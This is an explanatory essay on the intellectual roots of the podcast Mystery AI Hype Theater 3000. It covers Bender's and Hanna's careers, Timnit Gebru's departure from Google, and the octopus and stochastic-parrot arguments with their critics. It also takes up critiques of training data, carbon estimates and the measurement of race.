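# The intellectual roots of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000

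## What is the show, and how did its hosts come to work together?

Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 is a podcast and livestream in which two researchers mock texts they think oversell artificial intelligence, reading passages aloud. The hosts are Emily M. Bender, a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist and director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a small nonprofit. They started the show in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The name comes from Mystery Science Theater 3000, an American television comedy in which a man and his robot companions joke over the bad old films they have to watch.

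The show's jokes draw on research that predates it. Bender had argued that a machine cannot learn meaning from text alone. Hanna had studied how people make machine learning datasets and how those datasets treat race. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others, raises both concerns. Gebru left Google over the paper, though accounts differ on whether she was fired or resigned.

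### How an episode runs

The hosts record live on Twitch, a video streaming site, and later release the audio as a podcast. They spend most of the hour on one item, which they call the hype artifact. In 2025, the artifacts included a White House policy plan, a forecast of human extinction by 2030 and a promotional video by OpenAI's chief executive (Hanna, Muldowney and Bender, 2025, *Fresh AI Hell, Wrapped*). The hosts read a passage, stop to object, and read on. A guest who knows the field often joins them, as the lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar did for an episode on immigration enforcement. Viewers type comments during the stream, and the better ones are read out.

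The show ends with a few minutes of Fresh AI Hell, a run of short items that the hosts find too silly or too grim to pass over. Bender opens the segment by giving Hanna a prompt to improvise on, sometimes in song. The hosts brought a typical item to an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*, a management consultant's post proposing the equation "E = mc² + AI". Hanna said it left nothing to deconstruct.

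The format has barely changed since. In the episode *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), the hosts examined a news report about Democratic politicians' plans for AI safety, a blog post by the AI company Anthropic, and a bill on permits for data centers. In the Fresh AI Hell segment, they then covered chatbots used in place of therapists and a former senator lobbying for the data-analysis company Palantir.

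Bender keeps the candidates for the closing segment in a spreadsheet. By December 2025 it had 2,154 rows, 1,149 of them for items from that year, and the hosts had covered only 190 of those on air. They took this as a sign that the hype was speeding up, but it is weak evidence because the spreadsheet contains only what they and their listeners happened to notice, nearly all of it in English, and Bender had also become more systematic about saving links. The list also includes good news, since the most common tag that year, at 133 items, was for accountability and good pushback.

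### Three terms

The hosts rarely explain their basic vocabulary. A *language model* is a system trained to predict pieces of text from the text around them. Sánchez García and Gasser, in *Stochastic Parrots*, illustrate this with the English Bible. A program finds seventy-five different words that follow "In the" and counts how often each appears there. To write something new, it rolls a seventy-five-sided die weighted by those counts. If the die lands on "beginning", the program looks up what follows "In the beginning" and rolls again. Larger models replace the counting with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. When Sánchez García and Gasser wrote, these models could use up to about two thousand words of preceding text, compared with about eight for the best counting models. Companies now give their models a good deal of further training after this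 stage. The papers of 2020 and 2021 use "language model" only for the text predictor, which affects how far their arguments apply to models with that further training.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test items, such as exam questions or sentences to translate, with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give every system the same test and rank the systems by score. Sánchez García and Gasser complain that a handful of these scores set the direction of the whole field, although many of the tests have little to do with how people will use the systems. Bender and Hanna make the same complaint in a paper they wrote.

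Hanna's work on datasets belongs to *critical data studies*, which treats data as something people and institutions make and asks whose choices and interests it reflects. Much of the field's agenda had already appeared in "Critical Questions for Big Data", a 2012 essay in which danah boyd and Kate Crawford attacked the idea that a dataset becomes objective by being very large. The geographers Craig Dalton and Jim Thatcher popularized the field's name in 2014 with an essay asking what a critical data studies would look like.

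### Two careers and a writing group

Neither host set out to study AI. Bender works in computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and one strand of that research is writing grammars for many languages in a form that a program can use. Bender told Hendrix that this work is far from the debate about chatbots, except that it shaped Bender's view of what language is and what understanding it involves. In late 2016 or early 2017, Bender began a second strand, on how language technology affects society. The two strands came together as companies began to describe language models as machines that understand and think.

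Hanna first studied how social media affected politics and social movements. Around 2017 she turned to machine learning and asked, as a sociologist of technology would, who produces the data, in which institutions, and with whose labor. When Hendrix interviewed the hosts, Hanna was working on a history of ImageNet, the collection of some 15 million labeled pictures that helped set off the boom in machine vision. She wanted to tell it through the workers who labeled the pictures, not the researchers who usually get the credit.

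Bender and Hanna met on Twitter, joking about something neither could later recall. Hanna was already working with Amandalynne Paullada, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Remi Denton, on Twitter and elsewhere. In 2020, with everyone at home, the four researchers invited Bender to their weekly video meetings. The meetings led to "Data and its (dis)contents", a survey of criticisms of machine-learning data with Paullada as lead author, and "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark", which Raji led. When the papers were done, the meetings stopped, but the group chat continued. Bender told Hendrix that its members used it to "collectively and quietly roll our eyes".

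### The dispute at Google

While that group was meeting, Bender began a second collaboration. In September 2020 Gebru, who led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote to ask whether Bender had published anything on the ethical questions that large language models raise. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper on the subject together. Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* that Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three other members of the team. Their paper surveyed known problems and had no new experiments, and Mitchell expected readers to find it boring.

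In late November a Google executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take her own and her team's names off it, and gave her about a week. Gebru's manager read her a list of objections over Thanksgiving but, as instructed, did not give her the document. Gebru then offered to remove her name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, once she had made sure her team could cope. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google's AI lab, accusing the company of silencing marginalized people and calling its diversity paperwork pointless. Kacholia rejected the offer the next night and ended Gebru's employment, citing the email to the mailing list as conduct unfit for a manager.

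Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, gave the company's version in a message to staff, which Platformer printed in full alongside Gebru's email in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that the team had handed in the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. He also criticized the paper for covering the energy that large models use but ignoring newer work on making them efficient, and for raising the problem of bias without discussing recent research on reducing it. Gebru wrote that she had told the press and policy staff about the paper before drafting it, had sent it to more than thirty researchers, and had heard nothing of substance in two months.

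Both accounts of the process may be true, since warning the press office about a paper is different from submitting a draft for formal review. Dean acknowledged in his message that someone had approved the submission. Google's case against the paper's quality looks weaker. As Simonite notes, authors normally resolve complaints about missing citations by adding the citations, and the conference's own reviewers accepted the paper.

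The dispute over whether Gebru resigned is mostly about what to call her departure. She had set conditions and said that she would leave if Google refused them. Google refused, called this a resignation, and accepted it. "I hadn't resigned", she said in a statement that Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation* quoted; she had meant to resume the discussion after her vacation. Kacholia's email weakens Google's account, because it shows that the company chose the date: "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects."

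Google then suspended Mitchell in January 2021 and fired her on February 19, saying that she had broken security rules and taken confidential documents out of the company. According to Simonite's sources, she had run a script over her work email to collect notes on incidents she considered discriminatory. Her lawyers said that Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The paper came out in March with four authors, including Mitchell under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Bloomberg had counted seven, five of them at Google, in *Google Scientist's Abrupt Exit Exposes Rift in Prominent AI Unit*.

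Hanna, a sociologist, worked on the same team until February 2022. Gebru and Mitchell had persuaded executives to let them hire sociologists and anthropologists as well as computer scientists. Hanna's farewell essay, "On Racialized Tech Organizations and Complaint", applied sociological research on race in organizations to Google. She went to DAIR, which Gebru had founded in December 2021, a year after leaving Google. Gebru had told Simonite that researchers needed an alternative to being paid by the Defense Department or Google. Hanna describes DAIR as an institute that works with communities that AI research usually leaves out.

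The dates suggest that the show did not grow only out of a grudge against Google, although its first target was an essay by a Google vice president. Bender's main paper on meaning and the writing group's meetings both date from 2020, before Gebru's exit, and Bender never worked for the company. The dispute does seem to have led to Hanna's job outside the industry, and to a circle of people with good reason to distrust what AI companies say about their own products.

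### From group chat to stream

In the summer of 2022 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the vice president in question, published "Can machines learn how to behave?", an essay on whether language models understand. Hanna read it as an implicit attack on the people who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper. Bender usually answered such pieces with long Twitter threads, but this one had an estimated reading time of about an hour, and a written reply felt like too much work. Instead, the two hosts began reading it aloud on Twitch on August 31, 2022. Neither knew much about running a stream, and they had to download and learn new software partway through. They had planned to spend one hour on the essay, but it took three episodes.

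The hosts' accounts of how they got the idea differ a little. Part of their first explanation was lost from the recording, so Bender and Hanna (2022) repeated it a week later in the second episode, *Can Machines Learn To Behave?*, saying they had been "kicking around this idea for months" in group chats. In the shorter version Bender told Hendrix in 2023, the chat left over from the writing group was still going when the awful essay came along, and Bender proposed giving it the Mystery Science Theater treatment. Bender had never watched the program, but Hanna had grown up on it.

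By the show's third anniversary, Hanna and Bender (2025) had added an earlier step to the story. They recalled a different chat, which included Mitchell and probably Gebru. Someone had given a talk that was all hype, and Bender asked how to take down a hype artifact when it is a video. Mitchell suggested giving it the Mystery Science Theater 3000 treatment. The essay appeared later, and Bender asked who wanted to take part.

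The 2025 version is probably more reliable, even though it is the latest. It fits the 2022 remark that the idea had been around for months, which the 2023 version does not explain, and people seldom invent a memory that gives someone else the credit. The details are less certain, because Bender was unsure who else was in the chat. If this version is right, the joke came from one of the people Google had dismissed.

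At a book event in Seattle, someone asked why the hosts choose to do what the characters in the television program are forced to do. Bender answered that everyone has to sit through the hype anyway.

### Audience and book

For nine months the show existed only as a stream and its recordings. The hosts released the first episode as a podcast on May 31, 2023, when ChatGPT had already made AI a matter of public discussion. By September 2025 the podcast had reached 250,000 downloads over 63 episodes, or roughly 4,000 an episode. That is a respectable number for two academics reading white papers, though far smaller than the audience of the companies they mock. About half of the downloads, 124,000, came in 2025.

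Hanna credits the jump to *The AI Con*, the hosts' May 2025 guide to spotting and resisting the industry's hype, and the most popular episode that year was the book's launch party. In June, the hosts appeared on the radio program Techtonic (*Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, authors, "The AI Con"*, 2025). The Techtonic host's reading list included the Stochastic Parrots paper and the Data Workers' Inquiry, a project in which people who label and moderate data investigate their own workplaces. By then, Bender and Hanna had made more than fifty episodes and written a book together, though they had first met in person only that March. They have kept up the pace since, releasing episode 89 on November 24, 2026.

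## Why do the hosts say that language models do not understand?

The show's first three episodes were about an essay on whether language models understand, a question Bender had already addressed with Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Their 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argues that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is given. They also objected to how people used the word "understand". Researchers had written that BERT, a 2018 Google language model, "understands" how sentences relate, and journalists had repeated it. Bender and Koller wanted their colleagues to define such words as technical terms or stop using them.

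### Meaning as a relation

Bender and Koller use *form* for anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth and hands. A *communicative intent* is what a speaker wants to get across or bring about, and it concerns something outside language, for instance a window that the speaker would like open. They then define meaning as a relation between the two:

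M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intents, and M is the set of all pairs (e, i) such that a speaker can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e.

The same words can serve many intents, so a listener cannot work out what a speaker intends from a dictionary alone. Bender and Koller therefore add a second relation, C ⊆ E × S, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning s, the meaning that stays constant wherever people use it. A speaker chooses words whose conventional meaning suits the intent. The listener recovers that meaning, then guesses the intent from the situation and from what the speaker probably has in mind. In one of their examples, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon". The conventional meaning identifies only the emperor, and the listener has to work out that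 the photographer wants a hand tucked inside a coat.

A text corpus contains the expressions but neither of the other two sets. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained on it does not have enough information to learn M or C. The argument is complete at this point, and the thought experiments that follow are meant to make it persuasive.

### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type messages to each other through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at spotting patterns, and in time it predicts B's replies accurately. O has never seen the islands, so it could not pick a coconut out of a pile of fruit. One day O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

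At first A only wants to chat about the day, and O does this well. Small talk is mostly social, so O's replies have to fit the conversation rather than the facts on the island. A system can therefore converse well without having learned what any word refers to.

Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building it and asks how it went. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and cannot build anything. But these words turn up in the same contexts as "nails" and "mangos", and B used to answer messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends the same reply. A may well be satisfied, which is the part of the story that matters most for the podcast. A assumes that the message came from B and that B meant something by it, so A works out what B must be thinking and in doing so supplies all of the sense in the exchange.

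Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. A useful answer requires knowing what sticks and bears are like and reasoning inventively, so a stock reply won't work. O can't give a useful answer, and this failure would expose it as an impostor if A had time to notice.

The story contains two claims that people often conflate. The conceptual claim is that form alone does not give a system meaning. The behavioral claim is that a system trained on form alone will fail a sensitive enough test. In his 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle makes only a conceptual claim. He grants that a person following rules could produce perfect Chinese answers, but denies that any understanding takes place. Bender and Koller must also defend their prediction that the answers will go wrong.

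They also gave the bear prompt to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One completion was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. Of the model's five completions of "Three plus five equals", four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five, and one contained no number.

Bender and Koller's evidence from child development is less helpful than it seems. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds by hearing a live speaker but not by hearing a recording. If these studies carry over to machines, the television result means that even speech with matching images is not enough without interaction. Yet Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photos.

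### Java and the unit tests

A second thought experiment avoids guesswork about intentions. Suppose someone trains a language model on all the correct Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and then asks it to run a program. The meaning of a program is easy to state, since it is the function from the program's inputs to its outputs. But the model was trained only on code, and Bender and Koller argue that this data doesn't show how to execute a program. They call the test ridiculous and unfair, and say that this is the point, because the test requires something the training data lacks.

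Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which a programmer writes down what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. That would count as partial grounding, a connection to something outside the text.

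In *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long analysis written after the paper's conference presentation in 2020, Julian Michael shows why the condition is doubtful. In Java, a unit test often begins "assertEquals(f(x)," and the expected value comes next. To predict that value, a model has to work out f(x), or something close to it. The model doesn't need to be told that unit tests are special, because they come up in ordinary prediction. Michael adds that code contains other traces of how programs behave. For example, programmers nearly always index into an array with whole numbers inside its bounds.

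### From the octopus to the parrot

The following year Bender continued the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper over which Gebru lost her job at Google. Bender and her colleagues argue that people talking to each other share background knowledge, know that they share it, and keep track of what the other person thinks. People read in the same way, building a partial picture of the author even when they know nothing about that person. They do this with a language model's output too, although there is no author to picture, so its coherence is "in the eye of the beholder".

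"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, according to probabilities about how they combine and without reference to meaning. The octopus in Bender and Koller's 2020 thought experiment does the same when it replies to a message about a catapult using only the patterns in earlier messages. But the 2021 wording is stronger. Bender and Koller allowed that BERT had "probably learned something about meaning", a useful but incomplete reflection of it. The 2021 paper says that a model's text has no grounding in communicative intent, in any model of the world or in any model of the reader's state of mind. This version is easier to test, because researchers can look inside a network for a model of some part of the world.

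In *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading, Salvaggio (2026) also finds some of the three denials more convincing than others. The denial about intent seems strongest to Salvaggio. The denial about the reader is the hardest to accept, because companies now tune their models' output to please an imagined reader.

The paper's main addition is its focus on accountability. Readers assume that somebody meant what a sentence says and will answer for it, but synthetic text can enter a conversation without any such person. Bender and colleagues consider the objection that developers can steer a model toward a style or topic, which might look like intent. In a footnote, they respond that the test is whether the system, or the organization deploying it, is accountable for the truth of the output.

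Two of their examples show how this leads to harm. Researchers had shown that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could write in the persona of a conspiracy theorist, so an extremist group could use it to fill a message board with little effort and make a recruit feel surrounded by like-minded people. In the other example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. This time a person did mean something by the original text, but the Hebrew was fluent, so the police had no hint that the translation had lost his meaning. Neither example depends on whether machines could ever understand. A translation system with a rich model of the world could make the same mistake, and the police would still have needed someone accountable for the translation.

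### Does form alone rule out meaning?

Bender and Koller's conceptual claim follows almost directly from their definitions. If meaning is a link between language and something outside it, and the training data contains only language, then the data does not contain the link. Their critics mostly dispute the definition of meaning, or the inference from what the data contains to what a system can learn.

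In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject this definition. They hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, a view that philosophers call conceptual role. People have concepts of prime numbers, justice and quarks without having seen or touched them, and text records the kind of relations that define these concepts. Bender and Koller had already ruled this view out. They consider a web of relations between words a kind of deep syntax, because it leaves out what language is for. That seems right for "coconut", but it is much less obvious what the web leaves out for "prime number".

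Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words need a link to the world in order to refer, but argue that a speaker can inherit that link from other speakers. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) draws on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on its history in a community and not only on what is in the speaker's head. A person can talk about the mathematician Peano without having met him or knowing much about his work, because other people have passed the name down. Text also has a history of this kind, which may be enough for a model's words to refer.

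This reply may be correct, but it gives little support to the view that models understand. If words keep their reference no matter what produces them, then so do the words produced by the dice-rolling program that counts what follows "In the". *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explicitly concludes that even simple word-counting models produce meaningful text. A library also contains meaningful sentences without understanding them. The same paper raises a harder case, in which a model makes up a name for a new thing and there is no earlier user from whom it could inherit the reference.

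Bender's side also has support among philosophers. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have literal meaning only if the right kind of intention lies behind them, and that models lack such intentions. The field has not settled the matter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language-technology researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

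Michael's own example suggests that "form alone" is a poor place to draw the line. Suppose O has worked out, underwater, where every color word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words refers to. O then comes ashore, and A demonstrates the six endpoints. O can now use "lavender" correctly without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land". Bender accepted something similar in the conference chat, writing that a toehold in the world combined with the structure of language could in principle go "a long ways". On this view, text can supply most of what a system needs, but it is unclear how small the toehold can be.

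### Would the octopus get caught?

The behavioral claim is harder to test than it looks, because Bender and Koller say only that some sufficiently sensitive test exists. Michael points out that this is a weak claim because passing any particular test does not refute it. Bender said in the chat that the octopus was meant to show what is missing from a model's input, and that whether it could fool A was not really the point. That is a reasonable use of a thought experiment, but the story then cannot also be evidence about what models will be unable to do.

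In the paper, Bender and Koller made one definite prediction, that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". The prediction failed almost immediately, when the blogger Gwern Branwen tried their prompts on GPT-3, which was still a pure text predictor, and it got the arithmetic right. GPT-3 also gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear, but Michael discounts this because the model had probably been trained on similar advice and Branwen had to engineer the prompt. The arithmetic is harder to discount, because Bender and Koller had chosen it as a case where words must be interpreted in an external world.

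GPT-2's failures were poor evidence that it lacked understanding. A text predictor continues a prompt with plausible web text, which contains a lot of wrong sums and bad advice. Michael notes that even an atom-for-atom copy of a person would fail a test of whether its output was true if it were set to predict web text.

Bender and Koller mention another way to defend their thesis. If a model trained on separate collections of English and French text, with no translations, learned to translate as well as a model trained on paired texts, that would seem to contradict the thesis. But one could also conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. One could respond to any success this way, but someone who always does is no longer making a claim about behavior.

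Looking inside a model avoids some of this. Charles Jin and Martin Rinard did so in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), with an experiment close to the Java example. They trained a model on small programs that steer a robot around a grid. Before each program, the text showed several examples of the grid at the start and end. The model only had to predict the next piece of text, and the text never showed the grid between instructions. Jin and Rinard then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to identify the robot's state partway through a program. The probe became more accurate as the model's training went on.

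A probe might be working out the robot's state itself instead of reading it from the model's internal activity, so they added a control. They changed what the instructions meant and trained new probes to track the robot under the altered rules from the same activity. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model had come to represent what the instructions actually do.

Bender and Koller could reply that the examples of grids are input-output pairs, and so count as the partial grounding they had already conceded. But they conceded it only for models equipped to recognize such pairs, and nobody equipped this model to do so. And if text that happens to record results counts as more than form, then so do most of GitHub and any school textbook that prints the answers. The 2020 thesis would then hold, but it would apply to almost no collection of text that anyone trains on.

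Research on a commercial model provides similar evidence. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traces how one of the company's models completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model used an intermediate step that represented Texas, and replacing that step with a representation of California made it answer Sacramento instead of Austin. This result is hard to reconcile with the denial of "any model of the world", at least if a usable representation of which city is in which state counts as a small piece of one. It does not show that the model means anything by "Austin".

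### Training on more than text

Companies no longer build their main products by text prediction alone. They also train the models on images paired with text, on people's ratings of answers, and on the results of running code. Bender and Koller had described each of these as a way around their argument, or nearly one. In their first constrained example, a model could not learn what Java code means because it never saw a program run, but models now train on the results of running programs. In their second, a model was given English text and photos with nothing to connect the two, and captions now provide that connection. They also listed dialogues marked for whether the exchange succeeded as a promising source of grounding, and human ratings are a crude version of that.

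So the 2020 paper's premise does not apply to current models. This does not show that they understand. Bender and Koller say only that a system could learn meaning to the extent that its data represents communicative intent, and a thumbs-up represents little of it. But the octopus argument does not prove that a current chatbot understands nothing, so that claim needs a new argument or evidence about the particular system.

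The behavioral claim also faces harder cases than the bear example. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematics library certified the proof as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026).

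This is awkward for the octopus story, in which A accepted "Cool idea, great job!" because A was willing to find sense in it. A proof checker only accepts or rejects each step. Whatever Claude was doing, a human reader's generosity does not explain why the proof holds.

A defender of Bender and Koller can still fairly make two points. First, Claude did not work alone. Alpöge, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end. Second, formal proof is about as close to pure form as language gets, so success there tells us little about whether a model understands words like "coconut". But this second point concedes arithmetic, the example on which Bender and Koller made their firmest prediction.

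### Bender's clarifications in 2026

Five years after the parrot paper, its co-authors Bender and Mitchell each wrote about the phrase again. Bender published "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions", and Mitchell published an essay, denying in its title that AI is a stochastic parrot. In June, Bender also gave an interview to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, Bender said that the phrase described large language models used to generate synthetic text, that it was never a label for all AI, and that it was not an insult.

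The 2021 paper supports this, since the sentence that introduces the parrot refers only to "an LM". The restriction also follows from Bender's wider position. Bender (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and that grouping protein-structure prediction, chess programs and chatbots together is part of the sales pitch. Calling AI a stochastic parrot therefore means accepting a category that Bender wants to get rid of.

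Restricting the phrase to language models leaves open whether it fits current ones, which have had further training. Bender still makes its core claim, describing the phrase in the WHYY radio item *Artificial voices sound like us* as a way "to make vivid" that these systems are not understanding. As a general claim about current models, this now goes further than the 2020 argument can support.

The point about accountability has held up better because it never depended on what goes on inside the model. Accountability is central to how Salvaggio reads the phrase, as a description of systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and "operate without accountability". The footnote's test also separates cases that are hard to tell apart by asking whether a model understands. Alpöge released the Riemann proof under a name, in a form that outsiders could check by computer, and they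 did. But when someone asks a chatbot about a rash, the answer sounds confident even though no doctor has signed it.

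## What do they say is wrong with the data, and who makes it?

It is also hard to hold anyone accountable for a language model's training data, because nobody can say exactly what is in most of it. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" devotes two sections to the cost of large models and the contents of their training data. Hanna was not a co-author, but she had been asking similar questions about image collections and records of people's race.

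### An estimate 88 times too high

Bender and colleagues start with energy. They rely mainly on a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and others, who estimated that one neural architecture search, a training procedure in which a program tries out many network designs to find a good one, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person accounts for about five tonnes a year. Strubell also estimated that using such a search to gain a tenth of a point on BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, cost about $150,000 in computing.

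Bender and colleagues care most about who bears these harms. They ask whether it is fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to suffer the climate effects of ever larger English models when nobody builds comparable ones for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The 284 tonnes was about 88 times too high. A month after the paper came out, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) calculated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that the search had actually emitted 3.2 tonnes. Most of them worked at Google, which had run the search, and one was Jeff Dean, who had criticized Gebru's draft for ignoring research on efficiency. Strubell had assumed that every trial was full-size, but Google's engineers had tested designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best. That assumption made the estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organization,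 and Google's efficient chips and data centers accounted for the rest of the gap.

Patterson and colleagues add that later models can reuse the result of a search. Google's chatbot Meena did this, which saved 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced. But they also estimate that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, almost twice the figure they were correcting.

Strubell returned to the subject with Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues in *Misinformation by Omission* (2025). They complain that journalists took an estimate for one rare procedure and applied it to training any AI model, usually giving it as the lifetime emissions of five cars. The 2019 paper had also listed a training run with emissions of about 12 kilograms. However, emissions from ordinary training of large language models have since exceeded the disputed estimate. Google reports about 1,248 tonnes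 for its Gemma models, and Meta reports 11,390 tonnes for Llama 3, roughly what 2,300 people emit in a year.

Bender and colleagues therefore chose a bad example, but their concern has proved justified for later models. Patterson and Strubell agreed that developers should publish their energy use, but few do. Luccioni and colleagues found that the share of notable models released with direct environmental data peaked at 10% in 2022. In May 2025, 84% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, went to models whose developers had released no information that could be used to estimate their environmental impact.

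### How the web gets narrower

Bender and colleagues argue that even a very large sample of the web doesn't include everyone's views, because some people drop out at every stage between having something to say and appearing in a training set.

The first stage is who participates online. Internet users are disproportionately young and from richer countries. OpenAI collected GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Moderation then drives some people away. A study of Twitter documented cases in which the platform suspended people who had received death threats but not the accounts that sent them. People who move elsewhere become harder for a web crawler to find. Some older people, for instance, blog about age discrimination, but a crawler is less likely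 to reach a blog with few links to and from other sites.

Filtering removes still more. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier to pick out the crawled pages that most resembled GPT-2's training data, so the tastes of Reddit users shaped the later model too. Google's Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus leaves out every page that contains any of about 400 banned words, most of them about sex and a few of them racial slurs or white supremacist terms. The list also includes "twink", slang for a slim young gay man, so along with pornography the filter discards pages that gay people wrote for one another.

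The word list is public, so anyone can check what it excludes. The Reddit figure is weaker evidence because it describes the people who chose the links, not those who wrote the pages. Bender and colleagues infer from the stages above that white supremacist and misogynist views are more common in the training data than in the population, but they did not measure how common those views are in either.

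Bender and colleagues also worry that training data goes out of date. As the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors went back to articles about earlier police shootings and connected them to new ones. A model trained before such a change keeps the older descriptions, and retraining costs too much to do often. They call this problem "value-lock".

They call the wider problem *documentation debt*, adapting an idea from software engineering. A developer gets into this debt by collecting data without recording what it contains, and eventually the dataset is too large to document. Nobody can then trace a harmful output to its source material or hold anyone responsible for including that material. Bender and colleagues propose budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much data as the budget covers. Followed literally, this rule would almost certainly have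 prevented the development of GPT-3.

### Is size the problem?

In *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), the computational linguist Yoav Goldberg endorsed most of *Stochastic Parrots* but thought it was wrong to focus on model size. He pointed out that a small model can also learn from bad data, waste energy and repeat slurs. People might conclude from the paper's subtitle, "Can Language Models Be Too Big?", that small models are safe.

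Patterson's figures support this on the number of parameters. Google's Switch Transformer has 1.5 trillion, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but only a small part of the network is active at a time. Training it emitted about 72 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, compared with 552 for GPT-3.

Gebru answered on social media that the size of a model includes the size of its training data. Goldberg replied that the paper shows only that a large dataset is not enough to ensure quality, and gives no reason to think a large dataset is worse than a small one of equal quality. But documentation debt is a reason, because someone has to examine a dataset to know its quality, and this gets harder as the dataset grows.

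Goldberg's other complaint was political. He thought the paper assumed that a model should reflect the world as its authors would like it to be. He considered a model that reflects how people actually write just as legitimate. A program trained on text without slurs cannot recognize them, and a historian may want a model that preserves the prejudices of its sources. Some readers replied that the paper lists risks for developers to consider and does not say how every model must behave. Goldberg added that reading to his post and said he did not object to it.

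One reader made a better point in the comments, that raw web text is not a neutral record of how people use language, so anyone who wants a faithful model of language still needs to know whose language went into it. Bender and colleagues also object to deleting pages because of a single word, which makes their view closer to Goldberg's than he acknowledged.

### Race as a measurement

Researchers who test a program for racial bias usually sort people into groups, calculate a figure for each group and compare the figures. Under the rule called demographic parity, for example, a lender is fair if it approves the same share of each group. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) criticize researchers for treating race as a fixed attribute, like a date of birth, when they sort people. Hanna and her co-authors regard race as a social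 relation that depends on who is classifying whom and for what purpose.

The field's best-known dispute is over whether COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, treats Black defendants unfairly. Everyone in the dispute used race data from Broward County, Florida, but Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who started the dispute, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had decided each defendant's race.

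Drawing on the sociologist Wendy Roth, they list several things that "race" in a dataset might mean: how people describe themselves in their own words, the box they tick on a form, what an observer sees, what they believe observers see, or physical features such as skin color. Self-description may suit a study of voting, and an observer's impression may suit a study of police stops. The answers also change over time. Some studies have found that people describe their race differently after losing a job or going to prison.

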